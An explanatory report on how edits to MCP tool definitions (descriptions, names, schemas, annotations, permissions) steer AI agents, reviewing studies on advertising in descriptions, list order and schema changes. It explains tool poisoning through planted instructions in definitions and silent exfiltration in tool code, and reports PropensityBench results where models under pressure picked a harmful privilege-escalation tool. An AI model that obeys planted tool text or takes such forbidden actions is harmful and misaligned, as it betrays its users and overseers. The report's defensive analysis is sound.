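# How edits to an AI agent's tool definitions change its behavior, and how to review and test them

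## What is a tool definition, and how does it reach the model?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools. A tool is software that does something the model cannot do alone, such as looking up the weather, querying a database or sending an email. The model receives a tool definition, which contains a name, a description in ordinary language, a list of the inputs the tool takes, and sometimes a few labels describing the tool's effects. It usually doesn't receive the tool's code. The model uses the definition to determine whether to call the tool and what inputs to pass to it. Editing the definition can therefore change what the agent does even when the model, the developer's instructions and the tool's code stay the same.

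Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Anthropic counts ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the code editor Cursor among the products that have adopted it, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*. The maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main software kits in their July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An MCP server offers tools, and a client is the application that fetches their definitions, shows them to the model and passes the model's calls to the server. (In the specification, the application is the "host" and the "client" is the connector inside it, but people commonly use "client" for both.) The server may run on the user's own laptop or on a stranger's machine anywhere on the public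 internet.

### The parts of a definition

In MCP's format, the definition of a tool that searches a calendar might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "search_calendar",
  "title": "Calendar search",
  "description": "Finds events in the user's calendar. Use it before answering any question about the user's schedule. It does not cover other people's calendars.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
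    "properties": {
      "query": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Words to look for in event titles"
      },
      "from_date": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "First day to search, as YYYY-MM-DD"
      },
      "calendar": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["work", "personal"]
      }
    },
    "required": ["query"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
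}
```

The model writes a tool's `name` into its call, and the server uses it to find the right code. The name is also a clue to what the tool is for, which is why Anthropic's *Define tools*, a guide for developers, recommends starting it with the name of the service (`github_list_prs`, for example) when an agent has tools from several services. The model does not always see the name the developer chose, because the client may change it. If two servers both offer a tool named `search`, the Model Context Protocol specification advises the client to tell them apart, for instance by adding a prefix.

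The `title` is for people to read. In the official Python SDK, Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28* reserves the title for on-screen display and the name for "programmatic or logical use". So a user can approve "Calendar search" without reading any of the text that steers the model.

Most of those words are in the `description`. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and asks for at least three or four sentences on what the tool does, when to use it, when not to, and what it leaves out. The description above is a little short by that standard, but each sentence has a different purpose. The first lets the model match the tool to a request, the second tells it when to act, and the third should stop it from assuming that a colleague is free because the search returned nothing.

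The `inputSchema` is the formal list of parameters, which the model uses to fill in the arguments. Here the model must supply a query, and may supply a date in a fixed format and one of two calendars. It also reads any descriptions attached to the parameters. A schema can constrain the model more tightly than prose does. In the "strict mode" described in OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, calls reliably follow the schema, whereas otherwise the model only makes its best effort. MCP's schemas used to be fairly simple, but since July 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog, they can use any keyword of the current JSON Schema standard, including conditions and alternatives, so edits to this field can now affect behavior in more ways.

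The last part of the definition is the `annotations`, labels that state properties of the tool. The project's March blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes can destroy something, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool reaches external systems. If a developer leaves them out, the client should assume the worst on all four. The hints mainly serve the client, which might skip a confirmation dialog for a tool labeled read-only and show a warning for a destructive one. Whether the model sees them depends on the product. Anthropic and OpenAI don't list them among the basic fields of a tool definition in their general APIs, but OpenAI's guide to building plugins includes annotations, along with names, descriptions and schemas, in the metadata the model uses to decide whether and how to call a tool.

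### One request from start to finish

Suppose the user types, "Am I seeing the dentist next week?" Before the model can handle the question, the client needs a list of the available tools. It sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tool definitions, in several pages if there are many. A client that has requested the list recently may reuse its stored copy.

The client then sends the model provider a request containing the user's question, the tool definitions and usually a system prompt, in which the developer sets the model's task and rules before the user writes anything. The model reads all of it together. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the company's model, Claude, calls a tool when the user's request matches the tool's described capability and the answer is not already in the conversation. If the description ruled out searching colleagues'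 calendars, the model would have no reason to try, even if the code could do it.

In this case the description fits, and the model replies with a structured message containing the name `search_calendar` and the arguments "dentist" for the query and 2026-12-07 for the first day. This message is only a request and has no effect on the calendar until the client acts on it. The client can carry out the request, refuse it or check with the user first. If the client goes ahead, it sends the name and arguments to the server in a `tools/call` request. The server runs its code and returns a result, say an appointment on Wednesday at ten. The client passes the result to the model, which writes an answer or calls another tool.

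In OpenAI's account of the same cycle, the application sends the definition again in that second request to the model, along with the original question, the call and its result. A long task can involve dozens of such rounds. If the client receives a new definition partway through, the agent may finish the task with a different description of the tool from the one it started with.

Some applications don't send the model every full tool definition at the start. With many tools, the developer can give the model a search function and load a tool's full definition only after the model searches for it. OpenAI suggests keeping fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn, and recommends search for large or rarely used sets. A definition loaded this way reaches the model later, but then sits in the context like any other.

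### Why the model reads a definition as an instruction

The providers' documentation suggests that a tool's description affects what the model does, unlike a comment in source code, which helps the reader but doesn't change what the program does.

When a developer passes tools to Claude, Anthropic's API builds one system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool settings and the developer's own system prompt. The published template begins with a statement that the model has access to a set of tools, followed by formatting rules, the tool definitions and then the developer's prompt. OpenAI also inserts function definitions into the system message, using a syntax it has trained its models on, and bills them as input.

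A sentence that a stranger wrote on a remote server can therefore end up in the same part of the prompt as the rules of the company that built the agent. The surrounding JSON marks where a definition begins and ends, but neither guide documents a label marking the text inside as only a claim about the tool, not an instruction. Training could still teach a model to give a tool's description less weight than the developer's rules. Neither guide guarantees this, so one has to measure how far models do it.

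Providers probably can't simply stop tool descriptions from influencing the model, because descriptions are meant to direct it. Anthropic asks developers to state when a tool should and should not be used. OpenAI proposes an "intern test" of whether a person could use the function correctly given only the text the model gets. The Model Context Protocol specification gives the example of a shopping-basket tool whose description should mention that baskets expire after 24 hours, so that the model can take this into account before creating one. These are ordinary good practices, and they all produce text intended to change the model's behavior. A legitimate description might include the instruction "Use it before answering any question about the user's schedule." An instruction to do something the user never wanted would have the same grammar and the same place in the prompt. Tool poisoning,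 the planting of hostile instructions in a definition, relies on this similarity.

### The definition, the code and the permissions

What an agent does with a tool depends on the tool's definition, the code behind it, and the permissions that code runs with. Each can change without the others changing, and different people control them.

| | What it settles | Who can change it | What a user normally sees |
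|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | When the model calls the tool, and with what arguments | The tool's developer; a platform or gateway that keeps its own copy; an intruder who gets into either | A title or name, sometimes the description |
| Code | What happens once the call arrives | The tool's developer; whoever runs the server; an intruder on that server | The result, if the agent reports it |
| Permissions | What the call can reach, and whether someone must confirm it | The user; an organization's administrator; the platform; the developer of the agent; an intruder with stolen credentials | Login screens, settings, confirmation prompts |

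The calendar tool's developer could delete the sentence about using the tool before every scheduling question, and the agent might start answering from memory even though the search still works. The developer could instead change only the code, so that each search also copies the events to a third party. The model would make the same calls as before, and someone comparing the old and new definitions would find them identical. An administrator could also give the server's account the right to edit events as well as read them. This changes neither the definition nor the code, but any later mistake in either could do more damage.

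Permissions usually sit in settings outside the tool definition. For example, a developer who connects a remote server through OpenAI's interface can let the model's calls run automatically or require explicit approval for them. But permissions can also affect which definitions reach the model. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a server may show different tools to callers with different authorization, so a change in permissions can add definitions to the model's context or remove them. Platforms can also hold copies of definitions. When a developer submits a plugin to OpenAI for review, OpenAI's dashboard scans the server and imports its tool names, descriptions, schemas and annotations into the draft.

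Users see less of a tool definition than the model does. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends that applications show which tools the model has, indicate when it uses one, ask for confirmation, and display the inputs before sending them. These recommendations don't include showing users the full description. When the MCP maintainers reviewed annotations in March 2026, they knew of no client that displayed them in its approval prompts. They added that most clients treated installing a server as the sign of trust and drew no finer distinctions. A user who installs a server in such a client has, in effect, also trusted any description the server sends later.

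### What the protocol requires when tools change

The protocol revision that took effect on July 28, 2026 does a good deal to help clients keep up with changes to a server's tools, but much less to give users a say in those changes.

Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a server must answer `tools/list` with the tools currently available, and that set may change over time. The server may no longer vary the list by connection or change it as a side effect of another request on the same connection, though the list can still differ by authorization. Servers should also return the tools in the same order while the set is unchanged. According to the specification, this lets clients cache the list reliably and lets model providers reuse the work they have already done on an identical stretch of prompt. A stable order also helps reviewers, who don't have to check whether a reordered list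 contains a real change.

Every tool list must now carry a freshness time in milliseconds. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), a client that receives a value of 300,000 should treat its copy as fresh for five minutes, then fetch the list again the next time it needs it. The value is only a hint, so the server may change its tools before the time is up, and if a new fetch fails, the client may keep using the expired copy. Each page of a long list has its own freshness time, and the protocol does not guarantee that pages agree with one another, so a client can briefly hold part of an old list and part of a new one. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the default in the official Python kit is zero, which makes every list stale on arrival, and clients may ignore the hint altogether.

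Instead of waiting for its stored copy of the tool list to expire, a client can subscribe to change notices. It opens a stream and specifies which kinds of notice to receive, and the Model Context Protocol forbids the server from sending any others. If the server has declared that it supports notices for tools, it should send one when the list changes, and the client should then treat its stored copy as stale even if it has not yet expired. The notice doesn't include the old text, the new text or the reason for the change, so the client has to fetch the new list and compare it with the old one to find what changed.

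Clients do not always act on the notice that a server's tools have changed. In a bug report headed *MCP* on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user described a server that started with one tool, added a second and sent the notice. The second tool was unavailable until the session restarted, and the user found the same behavior in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One report is weak evidence about clients in general, and both products may have changed since. But it does show that the model may still have the old definitions after the server sends a correct notice.

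Clients must treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification of the previous November already contained this principle in slightly softer words. The rule exists because a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway, as the maintainers wrote in their March post. They advise anyone who needs a guarantee to use sandboxing or network controls. The documentation for the official C# SDK, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, is stricter, stating that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from an untrusted server.

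A client can obey that rule by ignoring the annotations. The warning in the Model Context Protocol overview covers "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations", which on a natural reading includes the free-text description too. A client can't ignore the description as easily, even though it is the text that most needs distrust, because without it the model would have to guess what the tool does.

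The revision's rules on tools, caching and subscriptions do not require the user to approve a tool again when its definition changes, and the Model Context Protocol changelog, which covers everything since November 2025, lists no such requirement. The closest provision is a principle in the overview that the application must obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, and that users should understand what a tool does before they authorize it. Because that principle applies to the call, a client could fetch a rewritten description, pass it to the model without telling the user, and ask the user to confirm the next "Calendar search". The user would have consented to the call, but that consent would hardly be informed. The overview also states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and leaves consent to the people who build the applications.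 The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol* (2026), guidance published in May, lists agents' ability to call new tools at runtime on their own among the protocol's risks. Whether anyone looks at a changed definition before an agent acts on it therefore depends on the approval rules of each platform and client.

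## How much do names and descriptions change what an agent does?

Rewriting a tool's description can change which of two equivalent tools an agent picks, even when the new text contains no instructions and no new facts. In one preregistered experiment, adding a few phrases of praise to a tool's description shifted how often the agent chose that tool by more than 40 percentage points. Rewriting can also change what the agent puts into its calls, how many steps it takes and whether it completes the task, though the evidence for these effects is weaker. Nearly all the experiments used small or older models, so the direction of an effect is more reliable than its exact size.

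### Praise without information

Developers often list their tools in public directories called registries, where they write the descriptions that agents read. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested whether advertising in these descriptions makes agents more likely to choose a tool. In each trial, a model received a request, such as a question about the weather, and had to call exactly one of two tools that could handle it. Both descriptions gave the same facts, but one might also begin with praise, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool". A script checked that the praise contained no numbers, units or capability words. Wang used neutral filler to even out the lengths and ran every pair in both orders.

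Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, then tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Nano picked the target tool in 53% of trials without praise, which is about chance, and in 96% with four kinds of praise combined (a superlative, a claim of popularity, an endorsement from unnamed experts and a promise of good results). The same praise raised mini's rate from 47% to 90%. Nano was tested on 11 kinds of task, but mini on only three because of the budget.

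A superlative alone produced much of this effect, adding 31 points for nano and 39 for mini. A checkable fact, such as the resolution of the forecast's grid, added 28 and 40, so a measurable claim had about as much effect as the words "world-class". Treating the two alike is somewhat reasonable, since a model can't verify either one before it calls the tool. But it means developers gain no advantage by stating specifications instead of superlatives.

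Pushier wording worked even better. To check the set-up, Wang reused two edits from experiments published in 2025. In those experiments, a mix of assertive phrases, claims of active maintenance and usage examples led GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B to use a tool more than ten times as often. Each of the two edits raised how often nano picked the edited tool by 49 points, close to the maximum possible in a choice between two tools.

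Three more kinds of task were held out until the analysis was final. On these tasks, the stacked praise still added 35 points for nano and about 31 for mini. No single kind of praise had a statistically significant effect, so the preregistered tests formally failed on these tasks. However, the tests could reliably detect the effect of a single kind only if it was 16 points or more. The whole analysis is provisional until two blind raters finish checking the phrases for factual claims.

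An earlier study, which Wang did not preregister, included models from other companies. A sales-heavy description beat a neutral one in 68% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 81% with nano, 82% with mini, 92% with OpenAI's o4-mini and 95% with DeepSeek-V3. These percentages probably overstate the effect in ordinary registries, because the sales text was longer than the neutral text and hinted at capabilities, and because Wang had chosen tasks on which earlier runs had shown large effects. Results were less consistent with text copied from live registries. Brave Search's own description beat DuckDuckGo's in nearly every trial with mini but in only half with Claude, and those two listings differ in brand and function as well as style.

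Developers have a reason to keep adding praise. Wang models a contest between equally good tools whose developers earn money for each call, where praise multiplies a tool's odds of selection by κ. In a registry with two tools, a developer gains by adding praise, whatever the rival does, as long as it costs less than (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) of the income from an even split. In the experiment, κ was about 23 for nano and 10 for mini, so the limits are 92% and 82% of that income, and a sentence of praise costs almost nothing. If both developers add it, they split the calls evenly again, and neither can remove it without losing calls.

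### When praise led to the wrong tool

Shifting calls between equally good tools does the user no harm, but praise could also lead the agent to choose a tool that can't do the job. Wang therefore also added praise to tools that were too limited for the request.

Praise made no difference when a tool's limit concerned a region or a language. Neither nano nor mini ever picked a weather tool that covered only the United States for a question about Nairobi. But when the limit was a number, praise made both models more likely to pick a tool whose limit was too small. Nano's rate rose from 16% of trials to 51%, and mini's rose from 0% to 21%.

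The failures were concentrated in tasks where comparing the limits took some thought. One request involved a 300 MB file, and the two tools accepted files of up to 5 MB and 2 GB. Nano picked the 5 MB tool in half of trials without praise and in 80% with it. When the task was to send a newsletter to 120 people and the tools allowed 3 and 500 recipients, nano picked the 3-recipient tool in only 20% of trials with praise. Wang split the results by type of limit after seeing the data, and six kinds of task are too few to show that mismatched units caused the failures.

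Other models may not share this pattern. In the earlier study, DeepSeek, o4-mini and mini never picked a praised tool with the wrong coverage, but Claude did so in 18% of trials. Some of those picks may be due more to position than to praise, because Claude tends to favor whichever tool comes second. Praise increased how often nano and mini picked a tool that required unneeded personal data by at most 3 points. However, the request in that test included a statement that no such data was needed, which users rarely add.

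Moving the numeric limit from ordinary prose into a labeled field reduced the effect of praise on nano. With the limit and the praise both in prose, nano picked the capable tool in 49% of trials. That rose to 75% when Wang moved the limit into a labeled field but kept the praise, and to 88% when Wang also removed the praise. With plain prose and no praise, nano picked the capable tool in 84% of trials, so it could compare the numbers well enough without the praise. For mini, the labeled field had no effect by itself, and only removing the praise helped.

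### The order of the list

A tool's position in the list can affect how often a model calls it. In Wang's experiment, nano and mini each called the first of two identically described tools about 86% of the time. In the five-model study's trials with two neutral descriptions, DeepSeek and OpenAI's models picked the first tool 80% to 97% of the time, while Claude picked it 21% of the time. Moving a tool to the top of the list would therefore get it more calls from DeepSeek and OpenAI's models but fewer from Claude.

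Position matters most when the text gives the model little other basis for choosing. Nano's position gap fell to zero when a coverage limit determined which tool was right. Praise could also outweigh position. Nano picked a praised tool listed second in 98% of trials and a plain tool listed first in 76%, though for mini the two rates were about equal.

The stable tool order that MCP now calls for is therefore also useful for keeping a server from changing an agent's choices by accident. But a client that combines tools from several servers still has to put them in some order, and installing another server may change that order even if every description stays the same. The risk is greatest for agents with several tools that do nearly the same thing, such as several calendar tools.

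### Labels and warnings

A registry or an agent's developer could try to alert the model to advertising. Wang tried three ways to do this in the five-model study. Two attached a notice to the sales-heavy listing, either a "Sponsored" label or a three-star rating that marked the tool as a commercial partner. The third was a warning in the system prompt that some of the tools were commercial partners. The table gives the results for three kinds of consumer task, with changes in percentage points.

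| Model | Picked the sales-heavy tool, no notice | Change with "Sponsored" label | Change with three-star rating | Change with system-prompt warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | −3 | −13 | +1 |
| o4-mini | 99% | −34 | −42 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | −26 | −32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 85% | −27 | −13 | +3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | −29 | −15 | −12 |

Wang did not test why the warning worked only on Claude. It may have been weaker on the other models because it didn't identify the partners. Without a label marking the tool to discount, a model has to infer which one it is from the style of the text. Claude's preference may also have been easier to shift because it was the weakest to begin with. The warning reduced it to roughly an even split, while the other four models started with a preference of 85% or more.

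Neither explanation is established. Each condition had only 120 to 150 trials per model, and several of these notices' effects become uncertain once the analysis allows for differences between kinds of task. Still, a developer who adds a general caution about tool descriptions to the system prompt shouldn't assume the model will act on it.

### Defects in real descriptions

Many tool descriptions are vague, incomplete or wrong. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gathered 10,831 MCP servers from public sources in March 2025 and used GPT-4o-mini to compare tool descriptions with the code behind them. They sorted the problems they found into 18 types.

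The most common problem was a tool name that other tools also used, usually a generic one such as `read_file`, with 7,894 cases, or about 73% of the servers. In 3,449 cases the description gave a parameter the wrong meaning, in 3,093 it didn't explain what the tool returns, and in 2,972 it didn't explain when to use the tool. A shared name causes trouble only when an agent has both tools at once, so the 73% figure makes the problem look worse than it is. A wrong parameter meaning can make a call go wrong on its own. All of these counts depend on classifications by GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

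Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, examined 856 tools on 103 servers. ("Smell" is programmers' slang for a sign of poor quality.) Three language models scored each description from 1 to 5 on six points, and an average below 3 on any point counted as a defect. At least one defect appeared in 97.1% of the descriptions, and 56% failed to state the tool's purpose clearly. The whole description of PayPal's official tool for making invoices was "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." Official servers scored no better than volunteers' servers. But the standard is demanding. For example, it penalizes poor or missing examples, though the researchers later found in their own tests that leaving examples out made no significant difference to success.

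Counting defects doesn't show which ones matter, so Wang and colleagues took 10 types of server and generated descriptions that were good or bad in one respect, without changing the code. They gave the tools random identifiers so that the names offered no clues. GPT-4o-mini then chose a tool for each of 100 requests per server type, which ranged from "Read file." to a full account of which file the user needed and why.

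| What the description got right or wrong | Selected when right | Selected when wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality: what the tool does and when to use it | 17.8% | 6.2% | 11.6 |
| Accuracy: agreement with the code | 15.9% | 7.1% | 8.8 |
| Completeness: parameters, results and side effects | 14.3% | 8.4% | 5.9 |
| Conciseness: no clutter or needless jargon | 10.6% | 9.1% | 1.5 |

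The paper reports the first result as "+11.6%", which is easy to misread as a relative increase. It is a difference of 11.6 percentage points between two selection rates, both measured on the same 1,000 requests. The model selected the clearly described tool nearly three times as often as the unclear one, but still in fewer than one in five requests. These rates don't measure whether the agent went on to do what the user wanted.

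The model can't see the code, so it can't directly tell whether a description is accurate. The accuracy result must therefore come from something else the accurate descriptions had in common, perhaps more specific wording about parameters. If so, a specific but wrong description might have done just as well.

How much each defect mattered also depended on how detailed the user's request was. With the tersest requests, clearly described functionality made a difference of 14.2 points and completeness 3.6. With fully detailed requests, the differences were 9.5 and 8.3 points.

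Wang and colleagues then assembled ten groups of five real servers that did the same job, and rewrote one server's description in each group to meet their standard. The model chose the rewritten server for 72% of requests on average. The researchers compare this with the 20% expected if the model chose at random. But models don't choose at random even between identical descriptions, so the same server's share before the rewrite would have been a better comparison. The advantage is probably real, since the rewritten server's share was at least 65% in every group, but its size is uncertain.

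### Do better descriptions help the agent finish the job?

Agents can call a server more often without users getting better results. Hasan and colleagues measured results more directly, using MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 realistic tasks in six fields. They had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the descriptions of the benchmark's tools to cover purpose, advice on use, limitations, parameters and examples taken from real calls. Four models then attempted the tasks.

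| Model | Tasks completed, original text | Tasks completed, rewritten text | Average steps, original text | Average steps, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

The paper's main figures, a gain of 5.85 points in success and a 67.46% increase in steps, are medians over these four models, and the results varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 gained 11 points, while GLM-4.5 took about twice as many steps for a gain of less than one point. Gains also varied by subject. All four models did better on finance tasks, by 15 to 32.5 points, but GLM-4.5 improved in no other subject.

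Some of the extra steps were useful. The benchmark runs several checks on most tasks, and the agents passed a larger share of them with the new descriptions, even when they didn't complete the task. On one navigation task, Qwen3-Next passed 10 of 11 checks, up from 8, but took 19 steps instead of 9. That improvement may or may not justify the extra time and money, since the benchmark still counts the task as a failure.

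The researchers also report that performance fell in 16.67% of cases, meaning four of the 24 combinations of model and field. Judging by the percentages, three of these declines were a single task each, which could easily be chance. In the fourth, GLM-4.5 completed five fewer of the 55 web-search tasks, but the researchers had also switched to a different search server for that field. So the experiment is weak evidence that fuller descriptions do harm.

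It is also weaker evidence of benefit than it appears. Only Qwen3-Next ran with both the old and the new text. For the other three models, Hasan and colleagues took the "before" figures from the benchmark's original publication, so any other difference between the two set-ups would be counted as an effect of the rewriting. Qwen3-Next did complete more tasks with the new text, and the gain was statistically significant. But it was the only model whose average number of steps fell, although the paper also reports that 74% of its tasks took more steps. To save space, it was given a shorter rewrite than the other models, without parameter explanations or examples. Longer descriptions may well cause longer runs, but these data can't separate that effect from the effect of the change in set-up.

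Adding more text did not always help. GPT-4.1 completed 67.5% of the finance tasks when the descriptions contained only the purpose and the advice on use, compared with 57.5% with the full rewrite. The advice for a stock-price tool included the useful fact that the end date should be a day later than expected. The section on limitations, also machine-written, mentioned a contradiction that the reader would have to resolve first. On navigation tasks, the same model did best with the full rewrite, completing 31%, compared with 20% with the shorter version.

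Similar averages can also hide changes in individual tasks. In five pairings of a model with a field, the researchers compared the full rewrite with the best-performing version. The agents completed 46 tasks with both versions, 15 only with the best-performing version and 11 only with the full rewrite. Some of these differences are presumably noise, because an agent may act differently on repeated attempts at the same task. But a developer who saw only the total might conclude that little had changed, even though some tasks that used to work for users now failed.

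### Search queries and tool names

Wording can also affect how an agent uses a tool that it would have chosen anyway. Anthropic's guide *Writing effective tools for agents — with agents* describes an example from the launch of Claude's web search. The company's engineers saw in Claude's tool calls that it was needlessly adding "2025" to its queries, which skewed the results. They corrected this by improving the tool's description. The guide includes neither the wording nor any figures, so this is an anecdote, though it comes from people who could see what their model was doing.

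According to the same guide, precise refinements to tool descriptions helped Claude Sonnet 3.5 reach a record score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill. The guide also reports that putting a service's name at the start or the end of a tool's name had "non-trivial effects" on Anthropic's evaluations, and that these effects varied by model. The two versions, such as `asana_search` and `search_asana`, would mean the same thing to a person.

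A tool's name can matter even when the model has been told explicitly what the tool does. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave models a task and two tools for completing it, one safe and one harmful. The models were told that both tools led to the same result and were warned about the consequences of using the harmful one. The safe tool then returned errors while the researchers put the models under pressure, for example with tight deadlines or scarce resources. The harmful tool had a revealing name in one version, such as `force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access`, and a bland one in the other, `enable_direct_log_access_mode`. Its function and the warnings were the same in both versions.

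o4-mini's score for choosing the harmful tool rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the tools had bland names. Sehwag and colleagues singled out o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 as the models most sensitive to naming. Both models are more than a year old, and their successors may respond more to the warnings. But a developer might make this edit with no bad intent, because the bland name is shorter and sounds friendlier.

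### Why the text alone doesn't reveal the effect

Two models from the same company and generation can respond differently to the same words. In Wang's experiment, on the three kinds of task that both models attempted, an endorsement from unnamed experts raised mini's picks by 24 points and nano's by 5, and the increase for nano was too small to distinguish from chance. Claude responded to none of the four kinds of praise when each was used alone, but it still preferred sales-heavy descriptions to neutral ones, so testing the phrases one at a time would have missed the effect.

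Changing the model can therefore change an agent's behavior even if every tool definition stays the same, and an edit tested on one model may have a different effect on another. Developers of public servers usually don't know which models will use their tool definitions.

The effect of an edit also depends on things outside the edited definition. Praising a tool in its description matters more if the rival tool's description has no praise. A clearer statement of purpose matters more if users write short requests. A tool's place in the list, which the developer may not control, can matter more than anything in its description. A reviewer who has only the old and new text can't see any of this.

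Reading an edit closely is still the way to catch a false claim or a wrong parameter meaning, but it is a poor way to predict behavior, because people tend to judge a change by how much information it adds. In Wang's trials, phrases like "world-class" affected the choice of tool about as much as a real specification did, yet a reviewer might approve such a phrase because it adds no information.

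## What do changes to schemas, permissions and the set of tools do?

Changes to the other parts of a tool definition, and to the settings around it, can affect which tools the model tries to call, what arguments it uses, and what the client allows without asking the user. Schema edits and new tools mainly affect the model, while annotations and permission settings mainly affect the client. The clearest measured effect comes from adding a tool that resembles one the agent already has. In one benchmark, adding one such tool cut the share of correct choices from 94.5% to 78%. Evidence on schema edits is patchier, and there is almost none on changed defaults or narrower lists of allowed values.

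### Edits to the input schema

Tools that do the same job often have very different schemas. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, counted 78 different sets of parameters among 169 tools named `send_email`. They also gave five models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, simple requests and a choice of two to five tools whose definitions differed in only one part. Schema differences shifted the choice more than differences in names or descriptions did. The descriptions differed in how fully they explained the tool, not in how much they praised it, so the result doesn't show that schemas matter more than the advertising Wang tested.

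Adding an optional parameter keeps every old call valid, but it can change which tool a model picks. Li and colleagues compared two email tools that were the same except that one had an optional `cc` field. In their test, the extra field changed the choice only when the user needed it. When the request didn't mention copying anyone in, the models picked the tool with the `cc` field in 45% to 63% of trials. When the request did, all five models picked that tool every time, even when it came second in the list.

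Edits may do more harm on longer tasks. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 edit the code of 123 real MCP servers over five rounds, choosing from 11 kinds of edit. Agents attempted the same 201 tasks before and after the edits, and another model scored their work out of 10. GPT-5.4's average fell from 7.23 to 6.24, Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 7.15 to 6.77. Nine of the 11 kinds of edit lowered scores, including the addition of optional parameters.

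These scores probably overstate the harm. The researchers kept only tasks that seemed solvable with the original tools, so almost any change could have made the tasks harder. GPT-5.4 also scored 12% lower when they ran some of the tasks on older versions of real servers, which suggests that part of the drop comes from using a different version from the one the tasks were written for. The figures for each kind of edit are rough, because when a server had undergone several edits, the researchers divided the change in score evenly among them.

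If a developer makes a parameter required and the user hasn't supplied a value, the model can ask for one, invent one, leave the argument out and get an error, or call a different tool. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) tested a version of this by planting look-alike tools among an agent's working ones. One kind had renamed parameters and a required argument that the agent couldn't supply, such as an API key. Six commercial models called this kind in an average of 0.8% of the tasks where it was present, but two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, did so in 24.5% and 29.2%. Strong models can evidently avoid a tool they can't fill in when a usable one is available. The experiment doesn't show what they do when there is no alternative, or when the missing value is easier to make up than an API key.

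Some clients don't show the model the new requirement. When a company connects its own server to ChatGPT, the model keeps using a stored copy of the input definitions an administrator approved. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, calls may still work after the developer adds an optional parameter, but after an incompatible change they can fail until an administrator updates the copy.

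Changing a parameter's default can change the result of a call even when the model sends the same arguments. Suppose a calendar search covers the next 30 days unless the model specifies otherwise, and the developer cuts this to seven. A model that leaves the parameter out will now miss an appointment two weeks away. It might specify a longer period if the schema states the new default, but it can't respond to a default that exists only in the code. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical programs, describes how the software between the model and the tool fills in defaults and rewrites arguments, so a call can satisfy the schema and still run the wrong operation. The study doesn't measure how agents respond when a default changes.

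Narrowing the allowed values could also cause mistakes that produce no error message. If a calendar tool accepts "work" and "personal" and the developer removes "personal", the model might search the work calendar instead and report that the user has no dentist appointment. Strict mode, which makes calls follow the schema, would prevent an error message here but could push the model toward the wrong calendar. Direct evidence is missing. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) list narrower types and replaced values among the changes they did not test. *MCPEvol-Bench* reports lower scores for a category that combines changes to constraints, data types and required status, so it is impossible to tell which kind of change was responsible.

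Models may also stick to usage they learned in training. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) tested this in a related field, code generation. In its tests, models that received both a notice of a modified programming interface and its documentation used the new version 87% of the time, but only 58% of their programs ran. One likely reason is that the models still used parameters the way they had learned in training. An agent could have the same trouble with a tool for a familiar service, though it reads the current schema with every request, which should help.

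### Parameter names and explanations

The best evidence on the wording inside schemas is a test in which Li and colleagues renamed an email tool's `to` parameter. When they renamed it `recipient_id`, the five models picked that tool over an otherwise identical one that kept `to` in only 1% to 10% of trials. When they renamed it `receiver`, the rates were 35% to 51%. `recipient_id` probably did worse because it sounds like an account number, while the user had supplied an email address. The preference for `to` largely disappeared when both tools had the same short explanations of their fields. Deleting an explanation that looks redundant could therefore eliminate most of a tool's calls.

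A bad parameter name can also make an agent choose a tool that can't do the job. In another test, the request asked to copy someone in, and only the tool with `recipient_id` had a `cc` field. GPT, Claude and DeepSeek picked that tool in 53% to 67% of trials and chose the one without `cc` in the rest.

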